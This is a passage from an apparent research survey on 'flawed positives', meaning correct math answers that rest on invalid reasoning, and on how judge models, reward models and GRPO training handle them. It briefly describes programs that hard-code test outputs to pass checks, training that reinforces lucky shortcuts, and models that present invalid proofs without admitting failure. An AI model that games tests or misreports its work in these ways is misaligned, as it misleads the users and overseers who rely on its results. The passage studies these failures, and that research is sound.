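| Any of the three verdicts flags it | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 99.2% |

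A judge model's repeated verdicts are not independent. If the model misunderstands a theorem, it will probably misunderstand it again on the next reading, and a majority vote will then repeat the mistake. Three matching readings therefore show that the judge is consistent, but they are weaker evidence that the verdict is correct than agreement among three experts.

Step-by-step checking has a similar weakness, because one false alarm fails the whole solution. If a judge wrongly rejects 4% of valid steps, and these errors are independent, it will pass 82% of sound five-step solutions but only 59% of sound thirteen-step ones. In MathOlympiadEval, the average solution has five steps and the longest has thirteen.

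### How often judges are wrong

Many of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in late 2024 missed errors. The study's score is also called F1, but it combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the judge must identify the first wrong step, with accuracy on sound ones. Averaged over the four problem sets, o1-mini scored 87.9, GPT-4o 61.9 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 61.2. Qwen's score was low because it missed many errors. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 90.9% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones, according to a breakdown reprinted by Xie and colleagues.

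Process reward models did even worse. Three that were trained on automatic labels averaged between 26.6 and 31.5. These labels rate a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored 56.5. Differences in the underlying models may explain part of this gap. But Zheng and colleagues point out that flawed positives can corrupt the automatic labels, since a wrong step often still leads to a right answer.

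Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench from PROCESSBENCH solutions with correct final answers, so judges could rely only on the reasoning. The judges commonly erred by flagging too much.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 87.5% | 91.4% |

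Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught almost every flawed solution, but three in ten of its flags were wrong. Ding and colleagues found that such judges often objected to trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction. FAPO-GenRM-4B is the same model trained further on labels from the larger Qwen3-32B, with a reward for placing the error close to the labelled step. It did slightly better than Qwen3-32B.

Gemini-2.5-Pro also flags too many solutions as flawed, though this is only partly reflected in its published score. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* compared Gemini's verdicts with expert labels on 859 solutions, 555 sound and 304 flawed. It reports an F1 of 0.90, which measures how well Gemini identifies sound solutions. Gemini flagged 295 (97%) of the flawed solutions but also 93 of the sound ones, so almost a quarter of its 388 flags were wrong. Its F1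 for finding flawed solutions is 0.85, which is still good, but that many false flags does not fit the paper's description of Gemini as making very few false accusations. The comparison may also favour Gemini somewhat, since the annotators could consult language models and Gemini had drafted the first version of the error categories.

The counts for each benchmark show how much the meaning of a flag can vary.

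| Benchmark | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28 of 29 | 8 of 42 | 22% |
| AMC 2023 | 105 of 107 | 17 of 129 | 14% |
| MATH | 44 of 44 | 50 of 272 | 53% |
| OlympiadBench | 118 of 124 | 18 of 112 | 13% |

Gemini wrongly flagged 13% to 19% of sound solutions, depending on the dataset. On MATH, more than half of its flags were wrong because most of the solutions were sound.

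A judge may also be more lenient towards text that resembles its own. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judge their own and one another's solutions to the same problems, with matching final answers. They measured leniency as the share of wrong solutions a judge passed minus the share of correct solutions it failed. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the difference was 66 percentage points on its own solutions and under 3 on those by a Mistral model. The Mistral model showed no such preference and passed nearly all solutions, whichever model had written them.

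All three judges were more lenient toward solutions with lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so text with low perplexity is close to what the model would have written itself. Tian and colleagues had removed every solution on which an answer check and a process reward model disagreed. This excluded any flawed positives that the reward model had flagged, so the bias may be larger or smaller for flawed positives. Still, the bias is a reason for caution when a judge comes from the same family as the model it judges, as when Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B on solutions by other Qwen models.

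Detection has improved since the first tests, especially among small models. On PROCESSBENCH, FAPO-GenRM-4B averages 83.3, far above GPT-4o and within five points of o1-mini. Xie and colleagues report 57.4 for their own 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 73.5 for the best one of that size. All of these judges build on models released in 2024 or 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may well do better. That improvement will be harder to measure because the first three experts often disagreed about where the error was in the most difficult problems, so a judge that disagrees with the final label is not always wrong.

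### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a usable estimate of the flawed-positive share if its error rates are known. Let p be the true share. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The flagged share f is made up of real flaws and false alarms:

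$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge flags 40% of solutions, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The true share of flawed solutions is then (0.4 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or 33%.

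The distortion is larger when flaws are rare. If 10 of every 100 solutions are flawed, the same judge flags 8 of the flawed ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. The estimated share of flawed solutions is then 26% instead of 10%, and 18 of the 26 flags are wrong. Someone who used those flags to remove bad solutions from a dataset would mostly remove good ones. The formula corrects the estimated share but does not identify which flags are wrong.

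The Gemini figures provide a realistic test of the formula. On MATH, Gemini flagged 94 of 316 solutions, or 29.7%. On the other three benchmarks together, its sensitivity was 96.5% and its specificity 84.8%. Putting those rates into the formula gives a corrected share of 17.9% for MATH. The experts had found 13.9%, so the correction removed about three quarters of the error. The remaining error arose because Gemini's specificity on MATH was 81.6%, about three points lower than on the other benchmarks.

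A small difference in specificity can therefore shift the estimate by several points, and researchers often have few expert labels for measuring specificity. For AIME, the specificity estimate comes from 42 sound solutions and has a standard error of about 6 points. If the judge flags a smaller share of solutions than its assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative result, which means the assumed rates are wrong for those solutions or the sample is too small.

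Comparing two models requires the judge's error rates on each model's solutions, because one model's style may be harder for the judge to follow. In the Gemini test, about half the solutions came from a model trained on final answers and the rest from one trained with a reward for its reasoning. Gemini wrongly flagged 16% of the first model's sound solutions and 17% of the second's, so false alarms would inflate both models' counts of flawed solutions to a similar degree.

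## How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

Researchers report that between 3.5% and 100% of correct answers are flawed positives. Much of this variation comes from the choice of problems, because flawed positives are rare on school arithmetic and common on olympiad problems. The share also depends on the model and how strict the judge is.

Two studies extend these counts to leading commercial models. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on IneqMath, a set of 200 olympiad-level inequality problems, and used judge models to check the steps as well as the answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 5,000 graded proofs by language models, including some for problems where the model had already found the right answer. Its 13 human graders had competed in the International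 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or come close to qualifying.

| Source | Problems | Model | Judge and standard | Flawed / correct answers | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | GSM8K | Twelve open models | Experts: any wrong or unjustified step | 7 / 200 | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | MATH | Twelve open models | Same | 94 / 500 | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | OlympiadBench | Twelve open models | Same | 161 / 500 | 32.2% |
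| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | Omni-MATH | Twelve open models | Same | 259 / 500 | 51.8% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | OpenMathReasoning | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Experts: any step that does not follow | 22 / 52 | 42.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | Chinese olympiad preliminaries | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Same | 24 / 52 | 46.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | IMO | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Same | 13 / 13 | 100% |
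| "Miracle Steps" paper, 2025 | Four benchmarks | Qwen3-4B, trained on answers only | Annotators: any error, even a harmless one | 152 / 403 | 37.7% |
| "Miracle Steps" paper, 2025 | 32 selected questions | GPT-5 | Annotators | 4 / 29 | 13.8% |
| "Miracle Steps" paper, 2025 | 32 selected questions | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Annotators | 8 / 27 | 29.6% |
| "Miracle Steps" paper, 2025 | 32 selected questions | Claude 4 Sonnet | Annotators | 11 / 26 | 42.3% |
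| "Miracle Steps" paper, 2025 | 32 selected questions | o4-mini | Annotators | 12 / 25 | 48.0% |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2025 | IneqMath | Grok 3 mini | Judge models: any of four flaws | 131 / 143 | 91.6% |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2025 | IneqMath | o1 | Same | 109 / 125 | 87.2% |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2025 | IneqMath | o4-mini | Same | 99 / 130 | 76.2% |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2025 | IneqMath | o3 | Same | 32 / 74 | 43.2% |
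| Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025 | MathArena | o3 | Experts: invalid proof, small omissions allowed | – | 33–41% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025 | MathArena | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Same | – | 8–11% |

The IneqMath counts come from multiplying the published percentages by the 200 problems. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the shares may differ for newer models.

### Why the share rises with difficulty

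Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and avoided taking too many from either the strongest or the weakest models. Among the solutions with right answers, the share with flawed reasoning rose with each harder problem set. Every model showed this pattern, and none had a notably higher share than the others.

Solution length explains little of the rise, although harder problems need longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. Solutions averaged about five steps on GSM8K problems and about eight on Omni-MATH problems. If 3.5% of five-step solutions contain a flaw, the chance of a flaw is about 0.7% per step, and at that rate only 5.5% of eight-step solutions would be flawed. Among Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, 51.8% were flawed.

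A better explanation is that on harder problems, sound solutions become rare faster than lucky answers do. Suppose a model solves a fraction s of the problems soundly and, on the rest, still gets the right answer with probability g. Then

$$\text{flawed-positive share} = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 10% of the time (g = 10%). If the model solves 90% of the problems soundly, about 1% of its right answers rest on flawed reasoning. That share is 9% if it solves half of them soundly, and 47% if it solves only a tenth. The share rises even though g stays the same, because the model reasons soundly on fewer problems.

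If none of a model's solutions are sound, all of its correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, however few there are. Guo and colleagues found this on the IMO problems, where DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B got 13 of 31 answers right without one sound solution. But 13 correct answers is a small sample. If a fifth of the models' correct answers to such problems had sound reasoning, all 13 in a sample this size would still be flawed about 5% of the time.

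The two models correctly answered 117 of the 146 problems with a final answer, and 58 of those solutions were sound. They therefore got the right answer on 59 of the 88 problems they did not solve soundly, or 67%. Blind guessing could not produce a rate that high on competition problems, so many of the flawed solutions must have contained a good method for finding the answer or a mostly valid argument with a gap. This rate, g, was 85% on OpenMathReasoning, 77% on the Chinese preliminaries and 42% on the IMO problems, where s, the share of problems solved soundly, fell to zero.

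The paper gives conflicting descriptions of its 57.7% figure for OpenMathReasoning, a dataset that developers use for training. In the text, it is the share of solutions with flawed reasoning, but in the table it is the share of right answers with sound reasoning. The table matches the other published numbers, since 30 of the 52 right answers had sound reasoning. The flawed share is therefore 42.3% of right answers, or 46.4% of all solutions if the four wrong answers are counted as flawed. Both shares are lower than the text's figure but still high for training data.

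The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning does not depend only on difficulty. In the expert labels from the "Miracle Steps" paper, pooled over its answer-trained and reasoning-trained Qwen models, this share is 13.9% on MATH, 45.3% on AMC 2023, 40.8% on AIME 2024 and 52.5% on OlympiadBench. The AIME is harder than the AMC, yet its share is lower. The difference could be chance, because the AIME figure is based on 71 correct answers and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. It could also be that AIME answers are harder to reach by luck.

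On OlympiadBench, the pooled share of 52.5% is far above the 32.2% that Zheng and colleagues found. The Qwen models may have been weaker on these problems, and the annotators of their solutions counted errors that did not affect the answer. The difference could also come entirely from the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded because their experts disagreed. If that rate held for right answers on OlympiadBench, and every discarded solution was flawed, Zheng and colleagues' share would rise to 0.7 × 32.2% + 30% = 52.5%. Some of the discarded solutions were probably sound, so this is an upper limit.

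Wang and colleagues did not count harmless slips as flaws, yet the share of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct's correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning still rose with the difficulty of the problem set. Counting such slips therefore cannot fully explain the rise.

### Answers that are easier to find than to prove

The highest shares of correct answers with flawed reasoning among leading models come from IneqMath, whose problems make it unusually easy to find an answer without proving it. For example, suppose the task is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C cannot be more than 2. A model that stops there and answers 2 is right, but it has not shown that 2 works for every other a and b. That takes a further argument, such as expanding (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 to get a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

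About half of the problems require finding the best constant in this way. The others give two expressions and six options for how they compare. IMO medallists wrote the test problems specially for the benchmark, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

Sheng and colleagues used one judge model to check the final answer and four others to check the reasoning. Those four check for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing or unsupported steps, rounded decimals where the argument needs exact values, and arithmetic mistakes. A solution passes only if all five judges accept it. On average, the models answered 43.0% of the problems correctly, but only 5.0% of their solutions passed. xAI's Grok 3 mini had the largest gap, with 71.5% of its answers correct and 6.0% of its solutions passing.

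Most of the failures were omissions rather than false statements. The judges found missing or unsupported steps in 85.0% of solutions, unjustified generalisation from examples in 59.7%, unsuitable rounding in 26.9%, and arithmetic mistakes in only 6.8%. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, and one solution can fail for several reasons.

Guessing among the options does not seem to be the main cause of flawed positives. A blind guess is right one time in six on the problems with six options and almost never on the problems that ask for a constant. If guessing were behind most flawed positives, their share of right answers should be higher on the multiple-choice problems, but it was slightly lower. Across all models, 39.0% of multiple-choice answers were right and 5.5% of solutions passed, so 86% of the right answers had flawed solutions. For the constants, 47.4% of answers were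 right and 4.5% of solutions passed, which puts the share at 91%. Substituting one convenient case evidently produces the right answer more often than choosing an option at random.

The judge models make mistakes too. On 80 solutions that people had labelled, the judges of examples, gaps and rounding were right 91%, 96% and 96% of the time, but the arithmetic judge was right only 71% of the time. Any one judge can fail a solution, so together they can wrongly reject more solutions than any single judge does. Of o1's 125 right answers, 16 had solutions that passed every judge. If the judges together rejected 40% of sound solutions and never passed a flawed one, about 27 of the 125 would be sound, and the flawed share would fall from 87% to 79%, which is still a large majority.

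The judges also could not see the full reasoning of models such as o1 and o3, because OpenAI does not release it. They saw only the shorter solution written for the user, so a step missing from that solution may have been present in the hidden reasoning. The solution is still incomplete for anyone who has to check it, especially since the models had been instructed to give "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps".

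The main test limited each reasoning model to 10,000 tokens, which also affected the results. Gemini-2.5-Pro got only 14 of 200 answers right under this limit, and 12 of those 14 solutions passed. Its low flawed share of 14% probably reflects the few problems that were short enough to finish. Gemini did much better with a higher limit, and 43% of its solutions to a sample of 40 problems passed. The pass rate for o3 levelled off at around 31% with more tokens, up from 21% in the main test. The pass rate for o1 was 8.0% at limits of both 5,000 and 40,000 tokens, so the token limit does not explain its flawed solutions.

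### Models with similar scores but different proofs

Two models can get nearly the same share of final answers right but differ widely in how many of those answers rest on flawed reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues showed this with 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark of competition problems from 2025. They kept only solutions with the right answer and had their graders check the proofs. Gemini-2.5-Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

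The share of o3's correct answers that had flawed proofs depends on how one reads the published figures. According to the paper, 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, which, taken literally, makes the flawed share 40.5%. But if 59.5% is o3's score over all the problems, and the loss of almost 30% is in percentage points, then o3 answered just under 90% of them correctly, and about a third of those answers had flawed proofs. Gemini's flawed share is between 8% and 11% on any of these readings.

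The sampling may have raised the shares. When a model answered incorrectly, Dekoninck and colleagues had it try again to collect a solution with a correct answer. If a model almost never solves a problem, a correct answer after several attempts is more likely to be lucky.

Correcting for grading errors matters more for Gemini than for o3, whose share changes little whichever way graders err. Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs in the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them, so Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each grader is wrong about 5% of the time. If graders are equally likely to fail a valid proof and pass an invalid one, a measured share of 8% corresponds to a true share of only about 3%. However, most of the disagreements arose because a grader had overlooked an error. When graders overlook errors, they pass too many proofs, so the true shares are higher than the measured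 ones.

Models rarely state that they could not find a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions from the whole corpus, and only 114 acknowledged failure. All but five of these came from o3, which was still more likely to write an invalid proof than to report that it had none.

The share of a model's right answers that rest on flawed reasoning varies from one test to another, and so does the ranking of models. On MathArena, o3 did notably worse than o4-mini, but on IneqMath, 43% of o3's right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 76% of o4-mini's. The length limit may explain part of the reversal, because it reduced the number of o3's right answers to 74 and may have left mainly the easier problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro's reasoning was flawed in 8–11% of its right answers on MathArena and in 30% on the 32 selected questions in the "Miracle Steps" paper.

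### Stronger and larger models

When models improve, a smaller share of their correct answers on the same problems should rest on flawed reasoning, because they solve more of the problems soundly. This seems to have happened on grade-school arithmetic. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured shares mostly between 11% and 20% on GSM8K. Two years later, Zheng and colleagues found only 3.5%, even though they counted any error and the earlier annotators had marked only major mistakes.

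On IneqMath, OpenAI's later models also did better than its earlier ones. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was 87% for o1, 85% for o3-mini, 76% for o4-mini and 43% for o3, although the length limit lowered o3's figure.

Increasing model size alone helps much less. Sheng and colleagues found that larger models gave more right answers, but the proportion of solutions that passed every judge hardly rose. This suggests that a larger share of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning. Larger models may be better at spotting a plausible constant or inequality without being much better at proving it.

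Training on mathematics can matter more than model size. Wang and colleagues compared general-purpose Llama models with Qwen models specialised in mathematics on AIME problems, and found that a much higher share of the Llama models' correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is more than 40 times its size. The Llama model more often skipped essential steps or made logical errors. These shares cover only correct answers, so the smaller model did not necessarily solve more problems.

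### Why the 32 selected questions give no general rate

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tested whether four leading models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. It used 32 questions that the paper's own 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had tried 32 times each, reaching the right answer at least once but only through flawed reasoning. Each leading model answered each question once, and human annotators checked the solutions. Between 14% and 48% of each model's right answers rested on flawed reasoning.

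These percentages show that strong models produce flawed positives, but they do not estimate how often this happens in general. Every question in the set can be answered correctly through invalid reasoning, because the Qwen model did so. This selection probably makes the percentages higher than they would be on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, but the experiment does not measure by how much.

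The selection may also affect some models more than others. A model that tends to take the same shortcuts as Qwen will have more chances to take shortcuts in this set than a model that tends to take different ones.

The samples are also small. Four of GPT-5's 29 solutions were flawed, which is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 31% on such questions. For o4-mini, 12 of 25 were flawed, and the range is about 30% to 67%. The difference between these two models is therefore probably real, though o4-mini's terse solutions may have made it look worse. The difference between GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro could easily be due to chance.

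Strict marking affects GPT-5's figure in particular. One question describes two rectangles, ABCD and EFGH, with D, E, C and F on a line and A, D, H and G on a circle, and asks for the length CE given the side lengths. The annotators faulted all four models for overlooking the different possible orders of the points on the line. With the rectangles on opposite sides of the line, CE is 104 if the order is D, E, C, F and 294 if it is E, F, D, C. But many readers would assume that the problem lists the points in order and would not expect a solution to discuss the alternatives.

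In another question, about pairs of positive numbers, the annotators faulted GPT-5 for not considering that a denominator might be zero. Omitting this check is a real gap, but an extra line can often fix it. If a more lenient judge excused both solutions, GPT-5 would have 2 flawed solutions in 29, or 7%, half the published figure.

### Choosing the best of many solutions

If a model can produce both sound and flawed solutions to a problem, generating many and keeping the best might remove the flawed ones. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N complete solutions and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Weighted self-consistency, a variant, adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

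They also tested two kinds of tree search, which build solutions one step at a time. The model proposes several next steps, and a process reward model estimates which are most promising. Diverse verifier tree search explores several separate branches and keeps the best continuation in each. Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort between steps that have scored well and steps it has rarely tried.

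With all four methods, accuracy generally rose with the number of solutions, whether Wang and colleagues checked only the answers or had people check the reasoning too. But the gap between the two measures remained, so correct answers were no more trustworthy with more solutions.

The scoring models are a likely explanation. The model that picked among complete solutions was an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the answer is right, so its score gives little reason to prefer a sound solution to a flawed one with the same answer. The tree searches used a process reward model, which scores individual steps, but process reward models of that period missed many errors.

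Dekoninck and colleagues had more success by selecting for proof quality. They had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then judge them. Without selection, 26% of the proofs were valid. Selecting proofs that o4-mini labeled correct, or scored highest from 0 to 7, raised the figure to at most 36%. Comparing proofs in pairs worked better. In the most thorough version, o4-mini compared them in a tournament with repeated rounds, and the overall winner was valid 47% of the time. On the larger of the two problem sets, which had 134 problems, the gain from this method was 17%.

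Pairwise comparison may help because a judge can miss a gap in one proof until it sees another proof that fills it. The results are good considering that the model was judging its own work. On a separate test, o4-mini was less accurate on its own proofs, judging 81.3% of them correctly, compared with 83.1% to 86.9% for proofs by other models.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured whether selection reduces the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues measured how many selected proofs were valid, and found that more than half were invalid even with the best method. Together, the studies suggest that selection improves reasoning only to the extent that the judge can recognise good reasoning.

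### Programs that pass their tests

In programming, a solution passes if it returns the expected output for every test input, even if it would fail on other inputs. In an extreme case, the program stores the expected outputs instead of computing them. The "Miracle Steps" paper describes such hard-coded outputs as a likely counterpart to flawed positives in mathematics, although its experiments cover only mathematics.

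The comparison is imperfect because a program that passes weak tests by returning stored outputs is itself wrong, and it fails when someone runs it on new data. This case is closer to a checker error than to a flawed positive, and better tests can make it less common.

More sampling can make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues cite Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), who found that when checks on code were imperfect, true accuracy fell as more computation went into generating solutions, because a growing share of the accepted programs were wrong.

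A calculation shows how that proportion can grow. Suppose a model writes a correct program in half of its attempts at easy tasks and in one of 1,000 attempts at hard tasks. In one of 100 attempts at either kind, it writes a wrong program that still passes the tests. If it tries many tasks once each, half of them easy and half hard, about 96% of the programs that pass are correct. Nearly all the passing programs are for easy tasks, because the model seldom writes one that passes on a hard task.

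If the model can retry each task until a program passes, up to 500 times, it ends up with a passing program for almost every task. On the hard tasks, a wrong program is ten times as likely to pass first as a correct one, so only about 9% of the accepted programs work. The model solves more tasks in total, but the proportion of accepted programs that are correct falls from 96% to about 54% over all tasks, and the test results don't show which ones are correct.

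## What one training update does to a flawed solution

GRPO treats all correct answers alike, as *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) points out, so each update makes correct answers with flawed reasoning more likely along with sound solutions. But flawed reasoning also produces many wrong answers, and the update makes those less likely. So an update may still favour sound reasoning on average. Xumeng Wen and colleagues formalised this idea as a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

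### The theorem

The theorem concerns a single question. Let p be the probability that a rollout's reasoning is sound, α the probability of a right answer when the reasoning is sound, and β the probability of a right answer when it is flawed. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). The main assumption is that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this logical coherence, and they expect it to hold because pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model a strong sense of what follows from what. They also assume that the group of rollouts is large, and that it contains both right and wrong answers. The average advantages are then

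$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean μ from each reward. Sound rollouts have an average reward of α, so their average after subtraction is α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β). Flawed rollouts have an average reward of β, so theirs is β − μ = −p(α − β). Dividing by σ gives the two formulas. Since α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative.

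Only the exact sizes of the advantages depend on a large group. Their signs hold on average for small groups too, because right answers have the higher advantage in any group with both right and wrong answers, and sound reasoning is right more often. A single small group can still be misleading. Suppose that on a hard question 2% of rollouts are sound, all with the right answer, and another 5% reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Then α is 100% and β is about 5%, but in 60% of the groups of 16 that contain any right answer, every right answer is a flawed positive.

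Any property that is more common among right answers than among wrong ones gets a positive average advantage, because nothing in the proof is specific to logic. Wen and colleagues use this to argue that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training because long traces are right more often than short ones. They add that the same effect may teach a model to write far more than it needs to on easy problems.

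### One question and 100 rollouts

Suppose a model writes 100 rollouts for one question, of which 30 are sound and 70 flawed.

| Reasoning | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 27 | 3 | +1.00 |
| Flawed | 14 | 56 | −0.43 |

Here α is 27/30, or 0.9, and β is 14/70, or 0.2. (Sound reasoning can still earn nothing if the model copies its result wrongly or the checker does not recognise the way it wrote the answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect reward checks, report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average.)

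The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.492. Each rollout with a correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.41)/0.492 = +1.20, and each rollout with a wrong answer gets −0.83. The theorem's formulas give an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.7/0.492 = +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.3 × 0.7/0.492 = −0.43 for flawed reasoning.

The −0.43 is an average over two groups that training treats in opposite ways. The 56 flawed rollouts with wrong answers lower the average, while the 14 flawed positives get +1.20 each. That is more than the average sound rollout gets, because three of the sound rollouts earned no reward.

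The advantage of a right answer is √((1 − μ)/μ), so it grows as right answers become rarer. If only one of 16 rollouts is right, its advantage is +3.87, whether it contains a derivation or a lucky guess. On the hardest questions there may be no sound rollouts (p = 0), as with the IMO problems that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B answered in the study by Guo and colleagues. The average advantage of flawed reasoning is then zero, but each right answer still has a positive advantage, so training can reinforce only flawed positives on such a question.

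### If training only reweights what the model already writes

Wen and colleagues conclude that the proportion of sound reasoning rises with every update. They do not prove that it reaches 100%, and under one simple assumption it levels off well below that.

The calculation below, which is not in the paper, assumes that training only reweights the rollouts the model already produces, multiplying the probability of every rollout with a correct answer by one factor and that of every rollout with a wrong answer by another. The 27 correct answers with sound reasoning and the 14 with flawed reasoning therefore stay in the ratio 27 to 14.

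| Rollouts | At the start | When 80% of answers are right | When all answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 27% | 53% | 66% |
| Sound, wrong answer | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Flawed, right answer | 14% | 27% | 34% |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 56% | 19% | 0% |

Sound reasoning rises from 30% of the output to 66%, in line with the theorem. Flawed positives also rise, from 14% to 34%, but their share of the correct answers stays at 14/41, or 34%. Once every answer is right, all the rewards are equal and training on this question stops, with a third of the solutions still flawed.

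Wen and colleagues expect a better outcome, though they do not derive it. They expect α to rise during training as reasoning becomes sounder, and β to fall as the model loses accidental links between bad reasoning and right answers. The gap between α and β would then widen, and sound reasoning would spread faster.

Under pure reweighting, β rises instead, because training reinforces the flawed rollouts with right answers and suppresses the other flawed ones. It climbs from 20% to 59% in the middle column and to 100% at the end, closing the gap. β could fall on this question only if the model changed in some way that the question's rewards do not directly produce.

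### The answer check as a noisy test of soundness

In research on unreliable rewards, Gupta and Joshi note that if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive of the answer check. α is then the check's true-positive rate, and β is its false-positive rate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO learns from such a check. Let q be the share of bad solutions to a question, η the learning rate, and J the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of good solution and one kind of bad,

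$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, bad solutions die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is below zero, bad solutions take over. A noisier check with J still above zero makes learning slower but leads to the same place. (With GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, the share of bad solutions levels off somewhere above zero.)

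Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and deliberately corrupted the rewards. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Held-out problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
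| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed close to J = 0, as the theory predicts. Training lasted only two passes through the data, so the experiment cannot show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one. False positives, which include flawed positives, did more damage than missed rewards at the same J.

The second row has the same rates as the 100-rollout example (α = 0.9 and β = 0.2). Taken at face value, the theory would predict that flawed reasoning disappears in that example too, but under pure reweighting, a third of the solutions stay flawed.

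The two disagree because they assume different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues corrupted each reward independently, so every wrong program had a 20% chance of earning a reward each time the model wrote it, and none had a higher expected reward than another. An answer check makes the same error every time. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 always gives 1/4, so it always earns the reward, while most other bad methods earn nothing. An average β of 20% can therefore include one shortcut that works 100% of the time, and training can lead the model to it. The result for random errors does not show that flawed positives disappear.

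A different part of the same theory fits the problem better. If "good" just means that the answer is right, the answer check makes few mistakes, so J is close to 1. Rad and colleagues group the solutions to a question into methods, each with its own probability, and a flawed positive then uses one of several methods that earn the full reward. In this model, methods that give wrong answers die out. Among the rewarded methods, whichever was most common at the start gradually displaces the others, whether or not it is sound, because the model samples it more often and so training reinforces it more often.

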